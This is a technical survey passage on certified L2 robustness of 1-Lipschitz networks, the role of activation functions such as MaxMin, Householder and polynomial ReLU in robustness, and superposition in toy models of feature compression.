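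Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives class $y$ the top score, with a lead of $m$ over the runner-up. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, which changes the scores by some vector $d$ no longer than $\delta$. The lead of $y$ over another class $j$ then changes by $d_y - d_j$. This is the dot product of $d$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and whose length is $\sqrt{2}$. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and the answer cannot change as long as

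$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With a lead of 0.5, the network is safe against any change shorter than about 0.35. The usual test radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A lead of 0.2 is enough for that. Researchers also report results at 72/255 (about 0.28) and 108/255 (about 0.42), and a lead of 0.5 is enough for the first but not the second.

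Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at the chosen radius. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. For example, *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) certified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, and PGD lowered the same network's accuracy to 64.1%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Gradient masking, which made earlier defences look robust, can't inflate certified accuracy, because the certificate depends only on the scores and the Lipschitz constant.

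Ordinary convolutional networks also have Lipschitz constants, but nobody knows their values, and multiplying the layers' constants usually gives an estimate that is far too high. Without a small known constant, a large lead guarantees little robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, plots the lead around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a lead of 10.2 and lost it within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network's answer was certified up to a distance of 0.24. Training must still reward large leads, or the certificates will be valid but too small to be useful.

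### Why ReLU is a poor fit

For the top class score to lead the others by a large margin, the scores must change about as steeply as the Lipschitz bound allows. This requires the gradient to keep its length as it passes back through the layers. A ReLU neuron that is off blocks its share of the gradient, and no other layer can make up the loss, because a 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it.

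The absolute value function illustrates how the weight constraint limits ReLU networks. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it is 1-Lipschitz. An unconstrained network can compute it with two ReLU neurons, as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The weights into the neurons are $(1,-1)$ and the weights out are $(1,1)$, and both vectors have length $\sqrt{2}$. The constraint requires dividing each vector by $\sqrt{2}$, so the network computes only $|x|/2$.

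Adding layers can reduce the loss but never remove it. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) considered networks with one output, norm-constrained weights and an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. They proved that such a network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The theorem covers ReLU, the sigmoid and softplus.

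Smooth activation functions often help adversarial training, but one that acts on single neurons can preserve the gradient's length only if it is a straight line. Preserving the length requires a slope that is always 1 or −1, and a slope that varies continuously can't change from one to the other without passing through zero. A nonlinear function of this type therefore needs the kind of corner that seems to harm adversarial training.

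Anil and colleagues also saw the problem in trained networks. When they limited the Lipschitz constant to 10 on MNIST, the ReLU network reached only about 8. Tighter limits also made ReLU neurons stay on for most images. In the worst case, about 10% were always on and so acted linearly.

The theorem rules out exact representation but not close approximation. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) proves that norm-constrained ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, including one with many outputs, as closely as desired on a closed and bounded region. The construction in the proof goes from input to output in $J$ small steps, which together multiply the result by $\cos(\pi/2J)^J$. This factor is 0.88 for 10 steps and 0.99 for 100, and each step is itself a network of many layers. Close approximation may therefore require extremely deep networks,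 and Goujon notes that the proof doesn't show whether training could find their weights.

Designers can also keep ReLU and change the layer around it. One type of 1-Lipschitz layer computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\lVert W\rVert_2^2}\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. With a single input, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, this is $x - 2\max(0,x)$, which equals $-|x|$ and has the full slope. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz networks with such residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

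### Sorting instead of switching off

Anil and colleagues proposed an activation function called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin:

$$\mathrm{MaxMin}(a,b) = \big(\max(a,b),\ \min(a,b)\big)$$

MaxMin turns the pair $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ into $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, and both have length 1. ReLU turns the same pair into $(0,\ 0.8)$, which has length 0.8. In the backward pass, MaxMin either swaps the two entries of the gradient or leaves them unchanged, so the gradient keeps its length too.

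MaxMin is still nonlinear, because the input determines whether the values swap. It sends both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, like folding a sheet of paper along its diagonal. A network using MaxMin can also compute the absolute value without reducing its slope. The first layer outputs $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$, MaxMin sorts them into $|x|/\sqrt{2}$ and $-|x|/\sqrt{2}$, and output weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ give $|x|$.

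The weight matrices must also preserve length, so designers usually make them orthogonal, meaning they only rotate or reflect vectors. Li and colleagues developed a way to make convolutions orthogonal, but each training step took about 3.4 times as long as with ordinary convolutions.

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, generalised MaxMin to the Householder activation, which leaves a vector alone on one side of a boundary and reflects it on the other:

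$$\sigma_v(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } v\cdot z > 0 \\ z - 2(v\cdot z)\,v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary. For a pair of values, $v = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives MaxMin, while $v = (1,0)$ takes the absolute value of the first entry and keeps the second. The network learns a $v$ for each pair of channels. Singla and colleagues also proved that if a continuous, piecewise-linear activation function preserves the gradient's length, its linear pieces on either side of a boundary can differ only by a reflection across it.

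*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) showed that MaxMin and all piecewise-linear activation functions with two segments needlessly restrict what a 1-Lipschitz network can represent, even for functions of one variable. The paper proposed the N-activation, which is provably more expressive. Its graph has three segments, with slopes 1, −1 and 1, and resembles the letter N.

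*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a large certified network, uses a still simpler function that takes the absolute value of a fraction $\beta$ of the neurons and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, this is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation, which the neighbouring orthogonal matrices can apply.

### Changing only the activation

On MNIST, Anil and colleagues found that MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy and larger classification margins than ReLU networks. Li and colleagues compared the two activations at estimating how far apart two sets of images are. Each estimate is a lower bound that rises as a 1-Lipschitz network uses more of its permitted slope. With orthogonal convolutions, the estimate was 8.28 for ReLU and 9.91 for MaxMin. When the convolutions were only prevented from lengthening vectors, the estimates were 7.06 and 7.39, a difference within the variation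 between runs. MaxMin therefore seems to help most when the weights also preserve length.

Singla and colleagues replaced MaxMin with Householder activations in CIFAR-10 networks of different depths. The certified accuracies are for a radius of 36/255.

| Layers | Clean, MaxMin | Clean, Householder | Certified, MaxMin | Certified, Householder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.78% | 76.30% | 59.18% | 60.12% |
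| 10 | 76.45% | 76.86% | 60.86% | 61.52% |
| 20 | 76.90% | 76.99% | 61.87% | 61.76% |
| 30 | 74.51% | 75.25% | 59.06% | 59.90% |
| 40 | 71.63% | 73.24% | 54.39% | 58.12% |

The largest gain came at 40 layers, where both versions did worse than shallower networks. At each activation function's best depth, the gain is only 0.05 points, from 61.87% for MaxMin at 20 layers to 61.92% for Householder at 15. Changing the training loss to reward larger certificates had more effect at large radii. In the 20-layer Householder network, it raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 30.99% to 36.04% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.65 points.

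Hu and colleagues also found small differences on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at 36/255 was 72.7% with MaxMin, 73.2% with absolute values on three quarters of the neurons, and 72.5% with absolute values on all of them. Once an activation function preserves length, the exact choice seems to matter little. The gain from replacing ReLU is less certain, because none of these experiments measures certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ReLU in an otherwise identical network.

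### The accuracy cost

The next table compares the LipNeXt network and BRONet, a certified network from 2025, with ordinary and adversarially trained networks from earlier sections. The proofs use L2 budgets, while the attacks use the same per-value budgets as before.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Budget | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Ordinary training, ReLU | 92.9% | 0% | about 8/255 per value | Attack |
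| Adversarial training, tuned Swish | 87.2% | 54.8% | 8/255 per value | AutoAttack |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 87.2% | 78.3% | L2, 36/255 | Proof |
| LipNeXt, synthetic images added | 92.7% | 81.7% | L2, 36/255 | Proof |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.8% | | | |
| Adversarial training, Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 4/255 per value | AutoAttack |
| BRONet, synthetic images added | 52.3% | 40.7% | L2, 36/255 | Proof |
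| LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | L2, 36/255 | Proof |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 22.4% | L2, 1 | Proof |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt nearly matches the clean accuracy of the ordinary network. The comparison favors LipNeXt, though, because this version has 512 million parameters and was trained with synthetic images, which would probably help an ordinary network too. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 19.8 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50, even though LipNeXt has two billion parameters, roughly 80 times as many.

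The robust accuracies are not directly comparable because the budgets differ. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a total change with an L2 length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74, which is 12 times the certified radius of 36/255. Adversarially trained networks therefore withstand attacks with much larger budgets, but their robustness is not proven. Brau and colleagues report that the best such network on CIFAR-10 reaches 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images.

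Designers can also trade clean accuracy for larger certificates. A LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, trained without synthetic images, had 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.3% certified accuracy at radius 108/255. AOL, an older design, reached 49.0% at that radius but only 71.6% clean accuracy. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting, and adding synthetic images raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%.

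### What the certificate does not cover

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, that mistake can be certified as readily as a correct answer.

The guarantee also covers only changes with a small L2 norm. A change with norm 36/255 (about 0.14), spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about 0.65 of one step on the 255-step scale. Brightening the whole image by a single step gives a norm of 0.22, which is outside the certified radius. Small rotations, shifts and changes of lighting usually leave the meaning of a picture intact but move its colour values much further than this. The network may handle such changes well, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

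Small changes to an input can also change its meaning, in which case keeping the same answer is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text that are based on the number of edits rather than on distances. One edit turns "now" into "not", so a classifier whose answer never changes after one edit will sometimes miss a reversal of meaning.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic and a correct Lipschitz constant, but software may provide neither. A common method for estimating how much a matrix can lengthen a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a test in which one widely used implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

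Certificates of this kind have not yet carried over to transformers. Attention layers, which move information between positions, multiply parts of the input together, so no single constant bounds how fast their output can change. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt avoids the problem by replacing attention with a fixed operation that shifts some channels to neighbouring positions.

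## A proof that the activation can decide whether training finds a robust network

Certified networks are robust because designers constrain every layer. For one simple kind of data, theorists have proved that training can also produce a robust network without constraints or adversarial examples, if the activation function suits the data. A two-layer ReLU network trained on this data is accurate but easy to fool. Training with a modified ReLU instead makes the network nearly as robust as any classifier can be.

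### ReLU networks on clustered data

Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and training favours some over others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, and it may explain why large networks usually do well on new data. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that implicit bias can also lead to networks that are easy to fool. Their proof covered only attacks on the training examples. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended it to new examples.

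Their data has $d$ dimensions and forms $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a label, +1 or −1, and a centre $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$. An example is a centre plus Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most 1 in each coordinate. The centres must be nearly perpendicular, and there must not be too many of them:

$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1\Big) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1}{10}$$

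The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, and its answer is the sign of its output $N_\theta(x)$. It trains by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a standard classification loss. Earlier theorems describe where this leads. Once the average loss on $n$ examples falls below $1/n$, the weights keep growing, but their direction converges to a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for

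$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

Training moves toward the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1, but it may not reach them.

Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every such solution classifies nearly all new examples correctly, given at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to flip the answer on nearly all of them. They also constructed an equally accurate ReLU network. On nearly all examples, its answer does not flip unless the input moves by more than $\sqrt d/8$. With many clusters, this distance is far larger than $\sqrt{d/k}$, so gradient flow does not find this more robust network.

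Making the network wider or starting from different weights does not help, because the theorem covers every width and every starting point from which training reaches a low loss. The same attack also works on all these networks, moving the input along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, where $y_j$ is the label of cluster $j$, in whichever direction opposes the correct answer. Similarly, adversarial examples made for one image network often fool another.

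### A polynomial ReLU

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied nearly the same data but changed the activation. They used $K$ exactly perpendicular centres of length 1, with noise of variance $\alpha^2/D$ in each of $D$ coordinates, and a network without biases. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, raises each neuron's output to a power $p$ and divides by a power of the length of its weight vector:

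$$f_p(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)^p}{\lVert w_j\rVert^{p-1}}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives ReLU. For an input of length 1, a pReLU neuron's output equals the ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With $p=3$, an input aligned with the weights produces the full ReLU output, while an input at 60 degrees to them produces a quarter of it.

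Min and Vidal compared two classifiers. If the first $K_1$ clusters are positive and the rest negative, these are

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\le K_1}\mu_k\cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k>K_1}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)$$

$$F^{(p)}(x) = \sum_{k\le K_1}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_k\cdot x)^p - \sum_{k>K_1}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_k\cdot x)^p$$

$F$ needs only two neurons, one pointing along the average of the positive centres and the other along the average of the negative ones. $F^{(p)}$ has a neuron for each cluster. Both are accurate on clean data when the noise is small. But Min and Vidal proved that a change slightly longer than $1/\sqrt K$ makes $F$ misclassify most inputs, while $F^{(p)}$ with $p\ge2$ withstands nearly any change shorter than $\sqrt2/2$ (about 0.71).

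### An example with four clusters

Take four centres along the coordinate axes, with the first two positive and the last two negative, and ignore the noise. Then

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_4)$$

At the first centre, $(1,0,0,0)$, $F$ equals 1. The smallest attack lowers $x_1$ and $x_2$ and raises $x_3$ and $x_4$, each by 0.25. This gives $(0.75,-0.25,0.25,0.25)$, where both sums are 0.5 and $F=0$. The input has moved by $\sqrt{4\times0.25^2}=0.5$, and any further movement in the same direction flips the answer.

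At this point, $F^{(3)}$ is $0.75^3 - 2\times0.25^3 = 0.39$, still well above zero, because cubing makes the two small responses to negative clusters almost negligible. The smallest perturbation that fools $F^{(3)}$ moves towards a single negative centre. The output reaches zero at $(0.5,0,0.5,0)$, a distance of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}=0.71$.

The gap widens as the number of clusters grows, because an attack on $F$ can spread its effort over all of them.

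| Clusters | Distance that fools $F$ | Distance that fools $F^{(3)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

### How the activation steers the neurons

When the initial weights are very small, training has two phases. The neurons first turn towards certain directions while staying small, then grow without turning much further. The activation determines those directions.

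If a neuron's output counts towards the positive class, each positive cluster that activates it pulls it towards that cluster's centre, with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the neuron and the centre. Suppose the neuron points along $(0.8,0.6,0,0)$. With ReLU ($p=1$), both positive clusters pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average direction, $(1,1,0,0)$. With $p=3$, the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. This favours the first cluster more than the neuron's own direction does, so the neuron turns towards the first centre. With $p=2$, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.6, which matches the neuron's direction, so it doesn't turn. The power $p$ therefore has to exceed 2 for neurons to separate the clusters in this way.

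### From conjecture to proof

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved the robustness of the two classifiers, but only conjectured that training finds them. They supported the conjecture with simulations and a partial theorem, which covers the first phase of training when the training set contains only the cluster centres.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the ReLU half of the conjecture, with the output weights fixed. It showed that gradient descent with small but finite steps makes each neuron's weights approach a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which is far from realistic. But the same averaging appeared in a simulation with only 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

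Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other half for every $p>2$ in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, and showed that no classifier can do substantially better. Centres with opposite labels are $\sqrt2$ apart, so an attacker who can move an input by $\sqrt2/2$ can reach the midpoint from either side. Any classifier must then fail on a share of inputs at least as large as the smaller class's share of the clusters. The trained pReLU network comes close to this limit when the noise is small.

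The proof assumes a squared loss, equal numbers of examples from each cluster, and very small initial weights. It also assumes that every cluster starts with a neuron clearly closer to that cluster's centre than to any other centre in the same class. Random weights in high dimensions don't satisfy this, because they are nearly perpendicular to every centre. In simulations, random initial weights still led to the robust solution, but the neurons took longer to align.

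With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, neither a four-layer ReLU network nor a tanh network became robust. pReLU also failed when the initial weights were large. It failed again without the division by $\lVert w_j\rVert^{p-1}$, even though the output weights $v_j$ could absorb that factor and give exactly the same functions. As with the rescaled versions of Swish, the difference must come from training. The success therefore came from combining a polynomial activation with a particular normalisation of the weights, not from the activation's shape alone.

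### Robust neurons and readable neurons

Each neuron in the robust solution responds to one cluster, so it is monosemantic, while each neuron in the ReLU solution responds to every cluster in its class. For example, if the positive class combined planes, cars, birds, cats and deer, a ReLU neuron for that class would respond to all five. This polysemanticity appears however wide the network is, so it isn't caused by a shortage of neurons. Superposition is a different explanation for why interpretable neurons and robustness might occur together.

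However, monosemantic neurons are not enough for robustness. If each of the four clusters has its own neuron but the network uses plain ReLU without biases, the output reaches zero at $(\tfrac23,0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, only 0.58 from the first centre. With $K_2$ negative clusters, this distance is $1/\sqrt{K_2+1}$, which shrinks almost as it does for the averaging solution. The network must also suppress weak responses from the wrong neurons. pReLU does this with the power $p$, while the robust ReLU network that Frei and colleagues constructed uses negative biases.

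Min and Vidal point out that B-cos networks, which other researchers designed to be easier to interpret, use a similar penalty on the angle between inputs and weights.

### Tests on images

Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks to classify MNIST digits, without adversarial examples. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| | ReLU | pReLU, $p=2$ | pReLU, $p=3$ | pReLU, $p=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
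| Clean images | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Per value, 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Per value, 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| L2, 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| L2, 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The gains are large, and clean accuracy barely drops. Accuracy also falls steadily as the attack budget grows, as expected without gradient masking. But the attacks that Min and Vidal describe all use gradients, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check. The budgets are also small for MNIST, where the test of saturated networks used 0.25 per value.

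When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, the pReLU neurons did not learn individual digits, so these results don't confirm the proposed mechanism. The hidden layer's values did spread over more directions than with ReLU, which Min and Vidal suggest may explain the robustness. pReLU also improved clean and robust accuracy on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, when they used a fixed, pretrained network to supply the features and merged the 256 classes into ten.

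Li and colleagues found more direct evidence for the averaging that makes ReLU networks fragile. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a small ReLU network, which they trained to separate the first five classes from the other five. Each neuron's weights aligned about equally with the features of all five classes on its side. When they trained the small network on the ten original labels instead, the weights for each class aligned mainly with that class's features.

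### Other ways to avoid averaging

The last experiment suggests a way to make ReLU networks robust. Li and colleagues proved that if each training example is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent gives each cluster its own neurons. Combining the resulting cluster probabilities into two classes gives a classifier that withstands changes proportional to $\sqrt d$, the best possible rate. The choice of activation is therefore decisive only when the labels don't identify the clusters. In full ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten-class labels also gave more robust two-class predictions than two-class labels did.

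The optimiser matters too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that when a two-layer ReLU network is trained on a different arrangement of Gaussian clusters, gradient descent finds a linear classifier, while Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step sizes, finds a nonlinear one closer to the best possible.

Real features are also rarely perpendicular, and correlation between them can favour averaging. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies a network learning to predict a number that depends on $k$ hidden directions. When every pair of directions has the same correlation $\beta$, the averaging solution is unstable for small $\beta$ but becomes a stable minimum above $c/(c+k)$, where $c$ is a constant. This threshold falls as the number of directions grows. The task differs from classifying clusters, so the threshold may not apply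 to pReLU.

Finally, a guarantee for gradient flow may be a poor guide to training with a realistic number of steps. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed a ReLU network with two neurons and two training points. Gradient descent approaches the most robust decision boundary, but the error after $t$ steps shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, so halving the error reached after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps. They note that the pReLU guarantee also covers only gradient flow. Training with pReLU may not be as slow, since ordinary gradient descent came close to the robust classifier within 600 steps in Min and Vidal's 2025 simulations. But those simulations used two-layer networks and synthetic clusters, and Min and Vidal have not tested pReLU throughout a deep network.

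## Superposition in a toy model and its link to adversarial examples

In Min and Vidal's proof, one activation function made neurons both interpretable and robust to adversarial attack. Superposition, in which features share dimensions, gives a more general reason to expect these properties together. It makes single neurons hard to interpret and lets an attacker disturb one feature by changing others. In toy models, where researchers can control superposition directly, vulnerability rises with it. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features a network represents, and networks with less interference in their final layer were hardly more robust.

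### Compressing sparse features

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so they made the features themselves the input. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses $x$ to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

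$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$, which is how much feature $j$ adds to the reading of feature $i$. Ideally, each feature would add 1 to its own reading and 0 to all others, but this is impossible with more features than dimensions. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the researchers choose.

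In one experiment, the model had 20 features and five dimensions. Without the ReLU, it always represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were dense. As they became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the least important. At first, the overlapping features formed antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, this arrangement of two features per dimension persisted over a wide range of sparsity.

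### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and one dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias. The compressed value is $h = x_1 - x_2$, so the two readings before the activation function are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$.

| Input | Linear output | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, its interference with the other is negative. ReLU sets this interference to zero and recovers the input exactly, while a linear output keeps it as an error. When both features are present at equal strength, they cancel and the model loses both.

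A short calculation shows when superposition reduces the error. Suppose both features matter equally and each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$. Storing only one of them, with $W = (1, 0)$, gives an average squared error of $p/3$, all from the missing feature. Storing both with a linear output doubles the error to $2p/3$. With a ReLU output, errors occur only when both features are active, and the average is $p^2/3$. At $p = 0.1$, the three errors are 0.033, 0.067 and 0.0033, so superposition with ReLU has a tenth of the error of storing one feature. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear model of this kind never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

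Whether to store both features depends on their importance as well as their sparsity. If the second feature has importance $I$, less than 1, the same calculation favours storing both only when $p$ is below $2I/(1+I)$. A feature one tenth as important as the other is worth storing alongside it only if each is active less than about 18% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained models across many combinations of importance and sparsity and found that the switch to superposition is abrupt, like a phase change in physics.

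Larger models also have positive interference, which ReLU alone doesn't remove. With five equally important, sparse features in two dimensions, the directions form a regular pentagon. Each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two features. ReLU removes the negative interference, and a negative bias can remove the positive interference. If the vectors are 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, a feature at full strength has an output of 1 and its neighbours have outputs of 0. But the same feature at half strength then has an output of only 0.28. Trained models use a slight negative bias as a compromise.

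### Changing the activation function

The activation function affects how useful superposition is because it determines how much interference reaches the output. The next table extends the two-feature calculation to other activation functions. It gives the average squared error when exactly one of the two features is active, with the same weights as before and no biases.

| Output activation | One feature stored | Both stored, in opposite directions |
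|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| ReLU | 0.167 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.176 | 0.038 |
| SiLU | 0.184 | 0.070 |
| tanh | 0.171 | 0.248 |

GELU and SiLU let a little negative interference through, so superposition still helps, though less than with ReLU. Tanh treats negative inputs as the mirror image of positive ones, so it passes on most of the interference, and storing one feature is better than superposition. These figures are rough, since training can also adjust the weights and biases.

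Experiments with trained toy models gave broadly similar results. In a comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said his team had replicated it and found quite different phase diagrams for different activation functions. Some seemed to cause more polysemanticity than others. An informal survey then tested 26 replacements for ReLU. Sigmoid extended superposition to many more features, including unimportant ones, while tanh almost removed it. GELU and softplus were among the functions with the most superposition. ELU and CELU, which let larger negative values through, had less.

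A plausible explanation for sigmoid's result is that its output is 0.5 at zero, so it needs a strongly negative bias to output a value near zero when a feature is absent. Negative interference then only pushes the output closer to zero. However, the pattern was so extreme that it may have come from a numerical error. The survey also started without hypotheses and used very small models. Its most useful finding may be that reconstruction error did not closely follow the amount of superposition, which suggests that some superposition can be removed without raising the error much.

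In all these experiments, the activation function comes after the recovery step. The compressed vector $h$ has no activation function, so its axes have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues also tried adding a ReLU there, with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. Features then lined up with neurons. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature, and as features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic. ReLU can therefore encourage superposition when applied at the output and readable neurons when applied in the hidden layer.

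The hidden ReLU in this version did nothing useful for the task. When the hidden layer had biases, training made them positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU is linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another model on a task that requires a nonlinearity, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. This model's neurons also went from monosemantic to polysemantic as sparsity increased. Many neurons had one main feature that activated them most strongly and several others that activated them more weakly. Researchers have seen the same pattern in language models, where a neuron often looks interpretable only at its highest activations.

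Penalizing the size of the toy model's hidden activations removes superposition but raises the error. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer later made toy models monosemantic by changing the initial weights and training method and by adding neurons. They suggested that, at least in some limits, monosemanticity may not hurt performance. Extra neurons do require more computation, though, and Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to be valuable in language models, where many features are extremely rare.

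### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can also appear when a layer has enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features because the directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes.

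Training can produce polysemantic neurons for other reasons too. Regularisation may explain the ones that Lecomte and colleagues found in networks with more neurons than they needed. The averaging neurons in Min and Vidal's ReLU networks are another example, since they appear at any width. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may also spread each feature over several neurons as a backup.

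Dropout is a case where polysemanticity and superposition can move in opposite directions. To measure superposition without knowing the true features, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that came from each dictionary entry. The number of effective features is

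$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give only 2.6, because the rarer or weaker features count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share dimensions. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with values taken directly from the weights. When Bereska and colleagues increased dropout in small networks, the number of effective features fell by up to half. They suggest that backup copies of features take up capacity, which leaves room for fewer features.

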